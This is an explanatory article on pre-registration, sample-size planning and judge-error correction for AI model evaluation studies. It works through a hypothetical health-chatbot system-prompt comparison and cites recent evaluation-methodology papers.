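# Pre-registration and phased designs for AI model evaluation studies

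## What an evaluation study fixes in advance

Pre-registration is a public, time-stamped record of a study's hypotheses, methods and planned analysis that researchers make before they collect the data. Medical researchers adopted it first, for clinical trials. Psychologists took it up after many of their published findings failed to replicate, and researchers who evaluate AI models have recently begun to use it. An AI evaluation study gives a model questions or tasks and scores its responses to learn how often it does something, such as give a correct diagnosis or help with a crime. Some of these studies also follow a phased design, in which each stage must pass a stated test before the next begins, so that problems can stop a study before it reaches the stages that need the most resources.

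Suppose a company runs a chatbot that answers health questions, and about one answer in ten contains advice that could hurt someone. An engineer rewrites the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before every user's message, and the team wants to know whether the new version halves the rate of harmful advice. They gather 400 questions, randomly assign half to the old prompt and half to the new one, and count the harmful answers.

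Before counting any results, a team comparing two prompts must pick a version of the model, since the provider offers several, and settle the wording of both prompts. It must choose the sampling settings, above all the temperature, which controls how much chance enters into each word. The same question can therefore draw different answers, so the team must also decide how many times to ask it. Scoring the answers requires a rubric, which is the written scoring criteria, and a judge, which is the language model that applies the rubric to the other model's answers. The judge needs its own prompt, as well as parsing rules that turn its reply into a number. Prompts, rubric, judge and parsing rules together make up the measurement instrument. The team must also decide what to do with refusals and empty answers, which statistical test to run, and what result would persuade the company to adopt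 the new prompt.

The way a team counts refusals can by itself change the result. Suppose the old prompt yields 20 harmful answers out of 200 and no refusals, while the new one yields 10 harmful answers, 100 harmless ones and 90 refusals. If the team counts refusals as harmless, the rate of harm has fallen from 10% to 5%, the halving that the engineer hoped for. If the team leaves refusals out, 10 of the remaining 110 answers are harmful, about 9%, and the new prompt has done little except make the chatbot refuse more often. Either rule is defensible, but a team that chooses between them after seeing both numbers will find it hard not to prefer the first.

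A team may also be tempted to change its statistical test after seeing the results. The 10% under the old prompt is the baseline rate, which is how often the behaviour occurs in the comparison condition. A false positive is a finding that the new prompt works when it makes no difference, and the significance level is the risk of a false positive that the team accepts beforehand, by custom 5%. The test produces a p-value, the probability of a gap at least this large if the two prompts were equally good. With 20 harmful answers under the old prompt and 10 under the new one, the usual two-sided test, which looks for a change in either direction, gives a p-value of about 0.058, so the result is not significant. A one-sided test, which looks only for improvement, gives about 0.029, which is significant. According to the textbook chapter *Preregistration and Transparency*, a researcher who switches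 to a one-sided test only because the two-sided one narrowly failed runs a 10% risk of a false positive while reporting 5%.

Choosing among two versions of the model, three wordings of the questions, two temperatures, two judges and three treatments of refusals already gives 72 possible studies. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) lists 31 such choices, from model family to how researchers batch requests. Vaccaro points out that trying one more configuration takes seconds and costs pennies, whereas researchers have to recruit and pay human participants. Specification search means trying many prompts, models, settings or analyses and reporting the one that worked. If researchers put a useless system prompt through ten independent tests at the 5% level, the chance of at least one success would be about 40%. Tests that reuse the same answers are not independent,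 so the real chance would be lower, but readers could not calculate it because the failures go unreported.

Registration deals with this by separating confirmatory analyses from exploratory ones. A confirmatory analysis is a test that the researchers specified before they saw the data. An exploratory analysis is one they chose afterwards, and it suggests hypotheses without testing them. The company might register the share of harmful answers as its primary outcome, the measure on which the main conclusion will rest. If somebody later notices that the new prompt works best on questions about drug doses, that is a hypothesis worth testing in a second study, not a confirmed result.

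### From clinical trials to language models

The idea of pre-registration dates back to at least 1966, when the psychologist Bakan, quoted in *Preregistration and Transparency*, wondered whether researchers should record in a central registry their decision to run a one-sided or a two-sided test. A colleague had suggested to him that researchers could instead mail themselves a letter and use the postmark as proof of the date.

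The registries came from medicine, where the US Food and Drug Administration promoted them from 1997, at first mainly so that patients could find trials to join. ClinicalTrials.gov opened in 2000 and now holds more than half a million entries, and the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors came to require registration at or before the enrolment of the first patient. The chapter gives Kaplan and Irvin's (2015) count of significant results in trials of drugs and dietary supplements for cardiovascular disease. Before registration was required, 17 of 30 trials had a statistically significant result; afterwards, 2 of 25 did. The drop is very large, but the count cannot prove that registration caused it, because the trials may have changed in other ways over the same years.

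Psychology followed after 2011, when Daryl Bem published nine studies claiming to show that people can sense the future. In one study, participants guessed which of two curtains hid a picture. They beat chance on erotic pictures, one of five kinds, with a p-value of 0.013, but a standard correction for five tests would have set the threshold at 0.01. Readers could not tell from the article whether Bem had predicted the effect for erotic pictures or had found it by looking through all five kinds. Four years later the Open Science Collaboration, a large group of psychologists, repeated a set of published studies. As Vaccaro notes, 97% of the original studies had reported significant results, compared with 36% of the repeats, and the effects in the repeats were about half as large.

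Ordinary registration puts a plan on record without requiring anyone to read it. A registered report adds peer review of the plan. The journal sends the introduction, method and planned analysis to reviewers before any data exist, and judges the study on those rather than on the results. This timing matters for model evaluations because a reviewer who spots a bad rubric can still get it changed. Registered reports are also much more likely than the rest of the literature to contain findings that contradict the study's hypotheses.

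### What a registration for an AI study contains

Every registration names a hypothesis, a sample, some measures and an analysis. A study of a language model needs more. The participant is software that its owner can alter, the questionnaire is a prompt that anyone can reword in a moment, and often a second model does the marking. Vaccaro offers a template with fields for all this. Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, take the eight fields of AsPredicted, a registration site with a deliberately short form, and set out what an experimenter with language models should put in each. Filled in for the chatbot study, with Vaccaro's pilot history in the last row, the form might look like this:

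| AsPredicted field | Entry for the system-prompt study |
|---|---|
| Data collected yet? | No. Nobody has put any of the 400 study questions to the model. |
| Hypothesis | The new system prompt lowers the share of harmful answers from one dated version of the model, which the team names by its full identifier. |
| Dependent variable | Harmful answers divided by all valid answers. An answer is valid if the judge returns exactly one of three labels: harmful, harmless, refusal. Refusals stay in the total. The judge's identifier and full prompt are attached. |
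| Conditions | Full text of the old and the new system prompt; temperature 1.0; a stated maximum length; one answer per question. |
| Analyses | Two-sided test of two proportions at the 5% level. The company adopts the new prompt if harm falls significantly and refusals rise by no more than 10 percentage points. |
| Exclusions | One rerun, with identical settings, of any answer without a valid label; after that the team drops it. If more than 10% of answers remain invalid, the team draws no conclusion. |
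| Sample size | 400 questions, 200 per prompt, from a named version of a named file. |
| Other | Pilot history: four wordings of the new prompt, tried on 40 questions that the main study leaves out. |

The limit on refusals in the "Analyses" row would have caught the ninety refusals of the earlier example.

The model's name needs the most care. "GPT-4" covers several models, so Vaccaro asks for the exact identifier, such as gpt-4-0125-preview. She also asks for the date of access and the version of the provider's interface, because a provider may change a model's behavior without changing its name. For a model whose weights anyone can download, the right entry is the checkpoint's hash (a fingerprint of the file) and any quantization (rounding of the weights to save memory).

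Researchers record prompts word for word in the pre-registration, including system messages and worked examples, because slight changes in wording or format can shift a model's answers. Vaccaro also asks researchers to commit to the judge's prompt and version, and to state what they will do when the judge refuses to score an answer or when evaluators disagree. In the chatbot study, the judge may refuse to score some answers because they contain dangerous medical advice.

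An evaluation study should set rules in advance for which outputs count as valid and what happens to the rest. Thomas and colleagues had models label peer reviews as human or AI-written, and identify which of two food diaries had fewer calories. An answer counted only if it contained one allowed label. They reran each invalid answer once under the same settings and dropped it if it failed again, and they discarded a model's results when more than half of its outputs were invalid. Gemini 3 Pro Preview produced no usable results on either task under any of the eleven configurations they tried. Without a rule written beforehand, the researchers would have had to decide whether to loosen the parser, reword the prompt or drop the model, knowing how each choice would affect the findings.

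Pilot history is the least familiar entry. Without it, a registration written after fifteen trial prompts looks the same as one written after none. Vaccaro therefore asks how many versions of the prompt the researchers tried, on which models, and whether early results shaped the hypothesis. Trying fifteen versions is not misconduct, since prompts need testing, but the researchers may have chosen the registered version because it gave the answer they expected.

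Thomas and colleagues doubt that the usual form of registration can protect such studies. It works in medicine because researchers commit to a plan before the data exist. But a researcher can run a released language model at any time, and so can see the results before registering. They propose registering a set of eligible future models and running the confirmatory analysis on the first one released afterwards. This works for claims about language models in general and for studies that use a model as a labelling tool. The chatbot company, however, needs to know about the model it is running now, so it can only promise that nobody has tried the 400 questions.

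A registration leaves room for changes to the plan. An amendment is a dated change made before the step it governs. A deviation is any difference between the plan and what the researchers did. Thomas and colleagues reported a minor deviation. Their registration of 25 March 2026 listed the models they had used in their pilot. The list did not include GPT 5.4, which had come out about three weeks earlier. They added it to the retrospective part of their study, disclosed this in a footnote, and explained that the confirmatory test did not depend on it. Vaccaro's template also has a staged option for studies in which the next step depends on pilot results, under a rule written in advance.

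### Two other formats

*PREP-Eval*, by Carro, Burnell and colleagues, divides an evaluation project into six phases, from setting goals to drawing conclusions. Evaluators register the study at the end of the third phase, after they have settled the goals, design and project plan. The registration may be public or private, but a private one can convince only the people who get to see it. Pilots come after registration, and evaluators may adjust the protocol in response if they document the change. They may also adjust the analysis plan after a first look at the full data, which is harder to reconcile with a confirmatory test, because an analysis changed at that point is exploratory even if the change is documented. The project ends with a final report that explains every deviation. The paper illustrates the protocol with five existing studies and one hypothetical one, so we don't yet know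 how well it works when a team follows it from the start.

In *EVALUATION CARDS*, a paper on reporting evaluations, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) extracted 730 recommendations from 52 papers on evaluation practice and used them to make a checklist with places for two registrations. The first comes before anyone builds the evaluation and covers what it will measure, the types of task, the level of access to the model and the criteria for choosing tasks. The second comes after the evaluation is built but before it is run, and covers the hypotheses, thresholds, decision rules and the score the evaluators expect relative to a baseline. Separating the two makes sense because the choice of tasks can bias a result before any model is tested. The cards themselves present published benchmark results in a common format and have no fields for these commitments. Reuel and colleagues fill the cards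 from published material, which seldom records such decisions, and rely on linked registration systems for the rest.

### What registration leaves undone

None of these forms can fix a bad measure. According to *Preregistration and Transparency*, registering a study does not in itself make it better or worse, but it lets other people see how severe the test was. Suppose the chatbot team's rubric marks as harmful every answer that fails to recommend a doctor. The study would measure how cautious the chatbot sounds, whether or not it was registered. A blog post on machine-learning research, *Exploring pre-registration for predictive modeling*, likewise warns that registration does not guarantee construct validity, the degree to which a score tracks the thing it is named after.

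A pre-registered study can still have too few questions to detect a real effect reliably. Power is the probability that a study detects an effect of a stated size if the effect is real. If the new prompt cuts harmful advice from 10% to 5%, a two-sided test with 200 questions per prompt has a power of a little under 50%. The team could complete the form and follow the plan exactly, yet still miss this reduction about half the time.

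## How hypotheses and baseline rates set the sample size

The chatbot team would have needed 432 questions per prompt, not 200, to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 10% to 5%. A team can calculate this number before asking the model any questions, but it has to assume how often the behaviour occurs under each prompt. If those rates are wrong, the sample size will be wrong too.

Suppose a second company plans the same kind of study for its own chatbot. It expects 20% of answers to be harmful under the old prompt and hopes that the new one will halve this to 10%. It assigns different questions to each prompt at random, and the model answers each question once. The company wants 80% power from a two-sided test at the 5% level. The number of answers it needs per arm, meaning under each prompt, is

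n = (z for significance + z for power)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ is the rate under the old prompt and p₂ the rate under the new one. These are the rates that the judge reports, and a judge that makes mistakes will usually bring them closer together.

The part in square brackets measures chance variation. If an answer is harmful with probability p, its variance is p(1 − p), which is largest when p is 50% and shrinks as p approaches 0% or 100%. Dividing the sum of the two variances by n and taking the square root gives the standard error of the difference, which is roughly how far chance alone tends to move the gap between the two observed rates.

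The z values are numbers of standard errors. In a two-sided test at the 5% level, an observed difference is significant if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. If the true difference were exactly 1.96 standard errors, the observed one would not reach significance about half the time, so the power would be about 50%. To reach 80% power, the true difference has to be 0.84 standard errors larger, or 2.80 in total. Setting p₁ − p₂ equal to 2.80 standard errors and solving for n gives the formula.

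In the company's plan, the two variances, 0.16 and 0.09, add up to 0.25, and the squared difference is 0.01. The square of 2.80 is about 7.85, so n is 7.85 × 0.25 / 0.01, or 197 answers per prompt after rounding up. For 90% power, the second z value rises from 0.84 to 1.28, so the company would need 263 answers per prompt.

### When the baseline rate is wrong

Suppose the true rates are 4% and 2%. The new prompt still halves the harm, but the variances add up to 0.058 and the squared difference is only 0.0004, so the study needs 1,139 answers per prompt. With the planned 197, its power is about 21%.

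The company would expect to see about eight harmful answers under the old prompt and four under the new one. Those counts give a p-value of about 0.24 and a 95% confidence interval that runs from a fall of 5.4 percentage points in the rate of harmful answers to a rise of 1.4. About four out of five such studies would fail to reach significance even if the new prompt really did halve that rate, so this result would not show that the prompt makes no difference.

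The same formula can be solved for the minimum detectable effect, the smallest effect that a study of a given size detects with the stated power. With 197 answers per prompt and a baseline of 20%, this is the 10 percentage points in the plan. With a baseline of 4%, the study could reliably detect only a fall to almost zero.

With 197 answers per prompt, the observed difference has to reach about 3.4 points to count as significant. If the true difference is 2 points, any significant reduction would overstate the benefit by at least two-thirds. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) explains that underpowered studies miss most real effects, and that the effects that do reach significance tend to look too large.

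A pilot study can help estimate the baseline rate, but a small one gives an imprecise estimate. If 8 of 40 pilot answers are harmful, the estimate is 20%, with a 95% interval from about 10% to 35%. Detecting a halving would take roughly 100 answers per prompt at the top of that range and more than 400 at the bottom. The estimate can also be wrong for reasons the interval doesn't cover. If the company wrote its pilot questions to provoke bad advice, they will produce more of it than ordinary users' questions do. Some designs let a team re-estimate the sample size partway through the study, under a rule it wrote beforehand.

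How the sample size changes with the baseline depends on whether the company cares about a fixed number of percentage points or a fixed proportion:

| Rate under the old prompt | Answers per prompt to detect a fall of 5 points | Answers per prompt to detect a halving |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1,091 | 20 |
| 50% | 1,562 | 55 |
| 20% | 903 | 197 |
| 10% | 432 | 432 |
| 4% | impossible | 1,139 |
| 1% | impossible | 4,671 |

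A fall of five percentage points is hardest to detect when the baseline rate is near 50%, where the variance is greatest, but a halving is hardest to detect when the behaviour is rare, because the difference shrinks with the rate and the sample-size formula squares that difference. At low rates, the power to detect a halving depends on the number of harmful answers rather than the number of questions. The study has to collect around 46 harmful answers under the old prompt and 23 under the new one, which takes thousands of questions at a rate of 1%.

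Jarmak advises teams to set the target at the smallest change that would alter their decision, not the change they hope to report. This can require a much larger sample. If a fall from 20% to 15% would be enough for the company to adopt the new prompt, it needs 903 answers per prompt, more than four times as many as it planned.

The smallest entries in the table are rough because the formula assumes that the observed difference is normally distributed, which is a poor assumption when there are few answers or few harmful ones. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) argue in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* that methods built on this assumption usually produce error bars that are too small on benchmarks of fewer than a few hundred questions, and they recommend Bayesian and frequentist alternatives. To plan the sample size, a team can simulate the study with the same test it intends to use.

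### How the hypothesis changes the number

A one-sided test replaces 1.96 with 1.64, which cuts the company's requirement from 197 answers per prompt to 155. But with this test, the company can no longer establish that the new prompt is worse.

A company that wants to show that a change does no damage needs a different kind of test. Suppose a new prompt is meant to make answers shorter, and the company hopes the harm rate will stay at 20%. The company has to fix a margin in advance, such as 3 percentage points, and use a non-inferiority test to show that any increase in the harm rate is smaller than that. An equivalence test also rules out a decrease larger than the margin. A non-significant difference wouldn't be enough, because a small study can miss a large effect.

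When the true rates are equal, the margin replaces p₁ − p₂ in the formula. A non-inferiority test at the one-sided 5% level, with a margin of 3 points and 80% power, needs 2,199 answers per prompt. An equivalence test needs 3,045 because the result must stay within the margin in both directions. A margin of 10 points would reduce the non-inferiority test to 198 answers per prompt, but the company might then accept a prompt that raised harm from 20% to nearly 30%.

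*SafeStart* (2026) applies a test of this kind to mixture-of-experts models, which contain many sub-networks called experts and use only some of them at a time. Running fewer experts saves computation but can make a model less safe, which the SafeStart method aims to limit. The method counts as non-inferior if the upper end of a 90% interval for the change in unsafe answers is below 3 points. The researchers froze all the settings before assembling the 889 requests for this test.

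A difference can be statistically detectable but too small to matter. In *The Paradox of Robustness*, Chun and Elkins (2026) tested whether emotional stories sway language models that have to decide cases by fixed rules. In an additional set of immigration cases, the stories shifted decisions by 0.8 points. This shift was detectable but within the margin of 3 points in either direction that Chun and Elkins had set beforehand.

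Registering more primary hypotheses can also increase the required sample size. Suppose the company registers eight, one for each of eight kinds of harmful advice, and will call the prompt a success if any of them is significant. Each test adds a chance of a false positive, so the Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by eight and tests each hypothesis at 0.625%. This raises the first z value from 1.96 to 2.73. The required sample rises from 197 to 320 answers per prompt if each kind of harm falls from 20% to 10%, and from 1,139 to about 1,850 if each falls from 4% to 2%.

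Holm's correction is less strict than Bonferroni's. It compares the smallest p-value with 5% divided by eight, the next smallest with 5% divided by seven, and so on, and stops at the first failure. It never rejects fewer hypotheses than Bonferroni, so a sample large enough for Bonferroni is also large enough for Holm. If the company instead required all eight reductions to be significant before it adopted the prompt, it wouldn't need a correction. But if the tests were independent and each had 80% power, it would have only a 17% chance of detecting all eight reductions.

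### When a study finds no harmful answers

Suppose the company also checks whether the new prompt ever leads the chatbot to recommend a lethal dose, and finds no case in 300 answers. If the true rate is p, the probability of seeing none is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. This probability drops to 5% when p is 0.99%, so a rate of about 1% is still compatible with the result. The rule of three approximates this 95% upper bound as 3 divided by the number of answers.

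*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) applies this calculation to public sets of harmful requests. If a model produces no harmful output in 520 requests, the upper bound on its rate of harmful output is 0.57%. With none in 2,100 requests, the bound is 0.14%. A model that produces harmful output once in a thousand requests would have a 73% chance of a perfect score on StrongREJECT, a set of 313 requests. Reducing that chance to below 5% takes about 3,000 requests. In a product that handles a million conversations a day, a rate of one in a thousand would mean a thousand harmful answers daily.

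A team can set a tolerance in advance and check whether the upper bound falls below it. *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026), which proposes a protocol for AI evaluation, set a 20% tolerance for false alarms. Its procedure raised no false alarms in 20 components where there was nothing to find. This gives an upper bound of 13.9% on the false alarm rate, which the paper counts as a pass. The arithmetic is right, but the data are also compatible with a false alarm rate of one in eight.

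Very low counts are just as hard to compare. *PresenceBench* (2026) studied how models adapt to a user's state. In one condition, 6 of 72 answers failed a minimum safety standard, compared with 1 of 72 from the unmodified models. The difference is 6.9 percentage points (95% interval −0.6 to 15.7). The paper treats this as a hypothesis for later work, not as proof that the condition does or doesn't reduce safety. If the observed rates were the true ones, a new study would need about 150 answers per condition, roughly double the 72 used here, to detect the difference with 80% power.

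### Repeated answers and related questions

Repeated answers to the same scenario aren't independent, because a scenario that draws harmful advice once is likely to do so again. If the company saves time on writing good test questions by putting 60 scenarios to the model ten times each, it will get 600 answers per prompt, three times as many as the plan requires, but they can't be counted as 600 independent answers.

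*Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) found this pattern when it sampled each prompt three times. In 81.7% of prompt-model pairs, none of the three answers failed, while several prompts produced a failure every time. A fourth answer to one of those prompts would add little information.

The intraclass correlation, written ρ, measures how alike the answers to the same scenario are. At zero, a repeat is as informative as a new scenario. At one, every repeat gives the same result. With m answers per scenario, the variance of the average is larger than it would be for independent answers by a factor called the design effect:

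design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

The 1 stands for each answer's own variance, and (m − 1)ρ is what it shares with the other m − 1 answers to the same scenario. With ten repeats and ρ at 0.5, the design effect is 5.5, so the 600 answers give as much information as about 109 independent ones. A hundred repeats per scenario would raise this only to 119, and the limit is 120, the 60 scenarios divided by ρ. To match 197 independent answers, the company needs at least 99 scenarios, however often it repeats them.

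Ignoring the design effect also produces false positives. If each prompt has its own 60 scenarios and the company treats all 600 answers as independent, its standard error will be too small by a factor of 2.3. A prompt that makes no difference would then appear to have a statistically significant effect about 40% of the time instead of 5%.

A correlation of 0.5 isn't extreme. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) had language models rate the same items ten times each. On one benchmark, the correlation among the ten ratings ranged from 0.50 to 0.93 across 21 combinations of model and prompt, so the ten ratings gave only as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones. Running a judge ten times on the same answer is therefore a weak substitute for scoring more answers.

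Even a small correlation between items from the same source can greatly increase the required sample size when each source has many items. *Why LLMs Give In* (2026), a study of models that yield to users' false medical claims, planned for 48 items per medical question and assumed a correlation of 0.05. The resulting design effect was 3.35, so the study needed 3.35 times as many items as it would have if they were independent.

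Different questions can be related too. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024), a paper from the AI company Anthropic, examined DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. Accounting for questions that share a passage made the standard error about three times as large, so DROP's questions provided roughly as much information as a thousand independent ones.

Whether an analysis resamples individual results or whole problems can change which models appear to differ. *PerfArena* (2026) compares 13 language models, or 78 pairs, on how efficiently their code runs. In one of its two competitions, 53 pairs differed significantly in speed when the analysis resampled individual results, and 42 did when it resampled whole programming problems, keeping each problem's results together.

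### Asking both prompts the same questions

The company can save many answers by asking the model every question under both prompts. Suppose that out of 100 questions, 8 draw harmful answers under both prompts, 12 only under the old one, 2 only under the new one and 78 under neither. The rates are still 20% and 10%. McNemar's test, the standard test for paired yes-or-no results, compares the 12 with the 2. It leaves out the other 86 questions because their results are the same under both prompts and so give no evidence about which prompt is better.

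The sample-size formula changes in one place. If r is the correlation between the results under the two prompts, the part in square brackets becomes

p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂) − 2r√[p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)]

In this example the correlation r is 0.5, and the company needs 103 questions, for a total of 206 answers instead of 394. If the true rates are 4% and 2% with the same correlation, it needs 600 questions per prompt instead of 1,139. The saving disappears if failures under one prompt are unrelated to failures under the other.

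*Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) calculated sample sizes for 40 comparisons between models on a public leaderboard and found that pairing typically cut the number of questions needed by more than half. Pairing also makes narrow margins practical. SafeStart's 889 requests are enough for 80% power with its 3-point margin if the method leaves the true rate unchanged and the two versions of the model disagree on no more than about 13% of requests.

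Miller's sample-size formula covers paired questions and repeated answers together:

n = (z for significance + z for power)² × (ω² + σ²_A/K_A + σ²_B/K_B) / δ²

Here δ is the difference to detect, ω² is the variation from question to question in the true gap between models A and B, and the two σ² terms are the chance variation in each model's answers to the same question. K is the number of answers per question. With one answer per question and yes-or-no scores, this formula is the same as the paired formula above. ω² already includes the correlation between the models, although Kotawala describes Miller's formula as unpaired.

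Repeats shrink only the σ² terms, but they can help more in a paired study than in an unpaired one, because pairing removes much of the variation between questions, which repeats can't reduce. In Miller's illustration, two models answer 198 questions, and raising the answers per question from one to ten reduces the minimum detectable effect from 13.2 points to 7.5. Miller calculated this reduction from assumed variances, although Jarmak describes it as measured.

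The illustration also contains an error. Miller assumes that each model's scores have a variance of 1/12 and that the two models' scores correlate at 0.5, and calculates ω² as 1/9. The correct value is 1/12; 1/9 would require a correlation of one-third. With the correct value, repeated sampling lowers the detectable effect from 12.9 points to 6.8, and unlimited repeats would lower it only to 5.7. The error also affects Miller's advice that new evaluations should contain at least 1,000 questions, which is based on a calculation that detecting a 3-point difference takes 969 questions when there is no chance variation in the answers. The corrected figure is 727. The formula is sound, but the number of questions a team needs depends on variances it has to estimate from its own pilot.

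Miller advises against setting the temperature to zero to get nearly the same answer every time, unless the team wants to study the model at that temperature. At zero, the model may always correctly answer a question that it gets right 60% of the time at the normal setting, and never correctly answer one that it gets right 40% of the time. The repeats then agree, but scores differ more between questions, and the average score may have shifted.

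### What published evaluations can resolve

Kotawala's 40 comparisons come from the first version of the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of models whose weights anyone can download. They cover five models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on four benchmarks. For each comparison, Kotawala calculated how many questions it would take to detect a gap of the observed size with 80% power, and called the comparison unresolved if the benchmark had fewer. Eleven of the 40 were unresolved: all seven with a gap of 2 points or less, four of the ten with a gap between 2 and 5 points, and none with a larger gap. With a Bonferroni correction for 40 comparisons, the number unresolved rose to 14.

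A resolved gap must be at least 2.80 standard errors wide, while a significant one needs only 1.96, so an unresolved difference can still be significant and the ranking can still be right. On MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of 12,032 questions, the models ranked eighth and ninth on a later version of the leaderboard differed by 0.86 points with a p-value below 0.01. Kotawala still counts the pair as unresolved, because detecting a gap of that size with 80% power would take 13,086 questions. Kotawala acknowledges that for a single pair this measure restates the p-value on another scale. It is more useful for deciding how large a future benchmark should be than for judging whether an existing ranking is right.

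Kotawala also tested the formula on the leaderboard data by drawing repeated samples of the prescribed size for three pairs with gaps of 6 to 10 points. The test detected the difference in 80% to 83% of the samples, close to the intended 80%.

When Kotawala treated the questions on MMLU-Pro as independent, four of the nine pairs of neighbours among the top ten models were unresolved. Six were unresolved when the calculation allowed for similarities between questions within each of the 14 subjects. For the models ranked fourth and fifth, which were 6.6 points apart, this raised the requirement from 433 questions to 13,621. The correlation within subjects was only 0.036, but it had a large effect because each subject had about 859 questions. The larger requirement applies if the 14 subjects stand for a wider range of subjects, but not if the claim is only about those 14.

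Newer and stronger models are no easier to tell apart on a small benchmark. *Legal Research Bench* (2026) put the same 413 questions to 13 models, and only two of the 12 adjacent pairs in the ranking differed significantly. Claude Opus 4.8, in first place, passed 42.9% of the questions, and GPT-5.5 passed 40.0%. Claude passed 52 questions that GPT-5.5 failed, and GPT-5.5 passed 39 that Claude failed, which gives a p-value of 0.17. With that much disagreement, detecting a gap of 3 percentage points with 80% power would take roughly 1,900 questions. The paper concludes that its results support tiers of models rather than a strict order.

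*MedHELM* (Bedi, Cui and colleagues, 2025), a collection of 35 benchmarks for medical tasks, reports its minimum detectable effects more fully than most evaluations. For each benchmark, it gives the average minimum detectable effect across all pairs of nine models. At 80% power, these averages range from 0.007 on MedDialog, where models summarise conversations between doctors and patients, to 0.092 on RaceBias, where they identify racially biased answers. A 5-point gap between two models on RaceBias would therefore be much too small to detect reliably. The average minimum detectable effect is 5 points or more on ten of the 35 benchmarks.

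Bedi and colleagues say these figures support the significance of the differences they found between models. But a minimum detectable effect describes the benchmark, so readers still have to compare it with the gap between two particular models. For MedDialog, where the figure is low, three language models rate each answer for accuracy, completeness and clarity, and MedHELM averages the nine ratings. These averages probably vary little from one answer to the next, which makes small differences detectable whether or not the judges are right.

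## How a judge's errors change the result and the number of expert labels

The second company needed 1,139 answers per prompt to detect a fall in harmful answers from 4% to 2%, but that number assumes a judge that never makes a mistake. A real judge flags some harmless answers and misses some harmful ones. Sensitivity (Se) is the share of harmful answers that the judge flags, and specificity (Sp) is the share of harmless answers that it passes. Researchers estimate both by having experts label a sample of the same answers and treating the experts' labels as the truth. If p is the true rate of harmful answers, the rate that the judge reports is

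q = Se × p + (1 − Sp) × (1 − p)

The first term is the harm that the judge catches, and the second is its false alarms.

A judge with 80% sensitivity and 95% specificity would understate the benefit of a new prompt that halves the rate of harmful answers from 4% to 2%. Out of 1,000 answers under the old prompt, 40 are harmful. The judge flags 32 of them and 48 of the 960 harmless ones, so the measured rate is 8%, double the true rate, and three-fifths of the flags are wrong. Under the new prompt, the judge flags 16 of the 20 harmful answers and 49 of the 980 harmless ones. The measured rate is then 6.5%, less than a fifth lower than before.

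The judge's errors multiply any true difference by sensitivity + specificity − 1, here 0.75, which reduces a difference of 2 percentage points to 1.5. False alarms also raise both reported rates, which increases chance variation. With reported rates of 8% and 6.5% in the sample-size formula, the study needs about 4,700 answers per prompt, roughly four times the 1,139 needed with a perfect judge. With 1,139 answers per prompt, its power would be about 28%.

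When harm is rare, improving the judge's specificity helps more than improving its sensitivity, because almost all answers are harmless. Raising specificity from 95% to 99% would cut the requirement to about 2,040 answers per prompt, while raising sensitivity from 80% to 99% would cut it only to about 3,200.

This problem is easy to miss in a pilot. If the true rate is 20%, as the company first expected, this judge's misses and false alarms cancel out and the measured rate is also exactly 20%. The measured rate is too high when the true rate is below 20%, and too low when it is above 20%.

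### Correcting the reported rate

Rearranging the formula gives the true rate:

p = (q + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1)

With a reported rate of 8%, this is 0.03 divided by 0.75, or 4%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) takes the correction from a 1978 paper by Rogan and Gladen and adds a confidence interval that accounts for uncertainty in both the judge's error rates and the reported rate. Lee, Zeng and colleagues simulated a judge with 90% sensitivity and 70% specificity, using 1,000 test answers and 200 expert labels. The usual 95% interval around the uncorrected rate almost never contained the true rate, except at a few values of the true rate where the judge's errors cancelled out. The corrected interval contained the true rate about 95% of the time.

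The correction increases the difference between the two prompts from 1.5 points back to 2, but it increases the standard error by the same factor. It therefore does not restore the lost power, and the company still needs about 4,700 answers per prompt.

Small errors in the assumed specificity also change the corrected rate a lot. If the company assumes a specificity of 93% when it is really 95%, the corrected rate drops from 4% to about 1.4%. If it assumes 97%, the rate rises to 6.5%, and if it assumes anything below 92%, the formula gives a negative rate of harm. Errors in the assumed sensitivity matter much less here. Assuming 70% or 90% instead of 80% changes the corrected rate only to 4.6% or 3.5%.

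Estimating a specificity of 95% to within 2 points either way, with 95% confidence, takes 457 harmless answers labelled by experts (1.96² × 0.95 × 0.05 / 0.02²). At a harm rate of 4%, experts would have to read about 476 randomly chosen answers to find that many. The remaining uncertainty about specificity would by itself leave the corrected harm rate uncertain by about 2.6 points either way. Simply counting the harmful answers among those 476 would give the rate to within about 1.8 points, so the company would do better to use the expert labels alone and ignore the judge.

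Lee and colleagues derived a general condition for when this happens. They compared the corrected estimate, assuming unlimited judge-scored answers, with an estimate that uses the same number of expert labels and no judge. By their condition, the company's judge is worth using only if the true rate is between roughly 12% and 67%. A judge with equal sensitivity and specificity never improves on the expert labels alone if both are below about 85%. On Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two models' answers, none of the seven judges they tested met the condition. GPT-4.1-mini met it on AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark. The corrected 95% intervals on Chatbot Arena were 18 to 27 percentage points wide.

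A team can reduce the uncertainty by choosing how many harmful and harmless answers the experts label. Lee and colleagues suggest a small pilot, with perhaps ten of each, to see which kind of error needs more labels. For the company's judge, the best ratio is about 13 harmless answers to each harmful one, whereas random sampling would give 24. The shortcut formula from Lee and colleagues gives about six to one because it uses the reported rate of 8% instead of the true 4%. The team can't get the additional harmful answers by sampling only those the judge flagged, because that sample would leave out the harmful answers the judge missed.

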